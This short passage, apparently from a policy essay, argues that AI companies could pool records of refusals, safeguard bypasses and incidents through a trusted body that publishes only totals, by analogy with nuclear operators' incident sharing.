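Even good records from one company would contain few serious incidents, so several companies would learn faster by pooling their records. Nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety incidents through international organizations, but *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* notes that nothing comparable exists for nuclear security. Operators have reason to keep security failures quiet. AI companies do too, and they also have competitors who could benefit from the details. The companies could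 give the details to a body they all trust and publish only the totals, if they agreed on what counts as a refusal, a bypass or an incident.
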